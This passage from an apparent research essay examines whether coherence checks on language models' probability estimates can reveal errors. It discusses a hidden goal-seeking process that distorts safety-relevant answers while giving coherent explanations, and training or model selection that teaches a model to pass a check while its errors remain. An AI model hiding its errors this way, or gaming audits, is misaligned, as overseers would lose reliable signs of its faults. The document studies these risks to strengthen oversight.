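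The Predictor's training penalty would be zero only when each probability matched the one that the data and the starting assumptions support. A coherent false account would therefore still be penalized unless the data or the assumptions favoured it, whereas penalizing Dutch books alone would not penalize the plague story. Training would also never reward an answer for its effects on the world, so the Predictor would have no reason to steer people towards a particular outcome.

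Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that coherent explanations might not reveal everything. A goal-seeking process hidden inside the Predictor could give generally coherent explanations and still distort the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a process would have to show up in the explanations or else keep up a coordinated pattern of errors over many questions. For the kinds of harm they consider, they prove that

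chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The mathematics is simple, and the dispute is about whether R and C are really small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think so, but their paper is a theoretical argument and does not measure either number in a working system.

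### Whether the check still reveals error after training

Once developers train a model to be coherent, overseers learn less from finding no incoherence. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, the penalty and calibration term reduced the median profit on negations nearly 200-fold compared with training on facts alone. An audit of negations would now find almost no incoherence, even though the share of new facts that the model got wrong fell only from about 17% to 15%.

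Removing incoherence after the model has answered can have the same effect. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, for the probabilities of dice events and their complements. On the test questions, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.137 on average. Dividing both probabilities by their sum reduced this gap to 0.002, but the average squared error went from 0.093 to 0.101, a difference small enough to be chance. The division removed a warning sign of error without improving the estimates.

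Training could also teach a model to pass a particular check. As a simple substitute for training, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to state the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations on negations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs. But large differences between answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and results on Bayes' rule didn't change significantly.

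Dragonevskiy found better transfer with real training. Copies of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, were trained with the penalty to be coherent about negations that began "it is not the case that". Their median profit on negations that began "it is false that", a wording they had not seen in training, was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for copies trained without the penalty. But 0.0052 was still about 700 times their profit on the wording used in training, so an overseer who tested only that wording would greatly underestimate how incoherent the model was.

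Some evidence suggests that training for coherence can make models more truthful. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats several methods of training without correct answers, including debate between models, as ways of making a model's behaviour coherent across contexts. In its preliminary experiments, coherence was a better proxy for truthfulness than the verdicts of a language model judge. If this holds more widely, a model trained this way would have fewer faults, but an audit might still be unable to find those that remained.

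The invented example of 1,000 answers shows why to measure both the share of faulty answers that the audit flags and the share of flagged answers that are faulty. Suppose training reduced the share of flagged answers from 40% to 4% among the 200 faulty ones, and from 10% to 1% among the 800 sound ones. The audit would then flag 16 answers. Half of them would be faulty, as before, but overseers would find only 8 of the 200 faulty answers instead of 80. If training removed violations mainly from faulty answers, the flags would also become less reliable.

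Dragonevskiy measured average coherence and accuracy after training, but not whether the remaining violations still pointed to errors. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of a model on negations and rewordings, but not on partitions or conditional probabilities, and comparing them with the original on questions with known answers. If partition violations identified errors as well in the copies as in the original, overseers could still rely on that check. The test should include questions on which the model has learned a consistent false account, since coherence training is least likely to remove those errors.

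Developers might also leave coherence out of training. Andrews cites experiments by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model only on the outcomes of forecasting questions and found that its forecasts also became more coherent. A developer could similarly train on questions with known answers, then check the model's coherence on questions without known answers. But this would protect the check only if nobody used it to choose between models. A developer who trains twenty versions and releases the one with the fewest violations is also selecting for the ability to pass, even if violations were never used in training.
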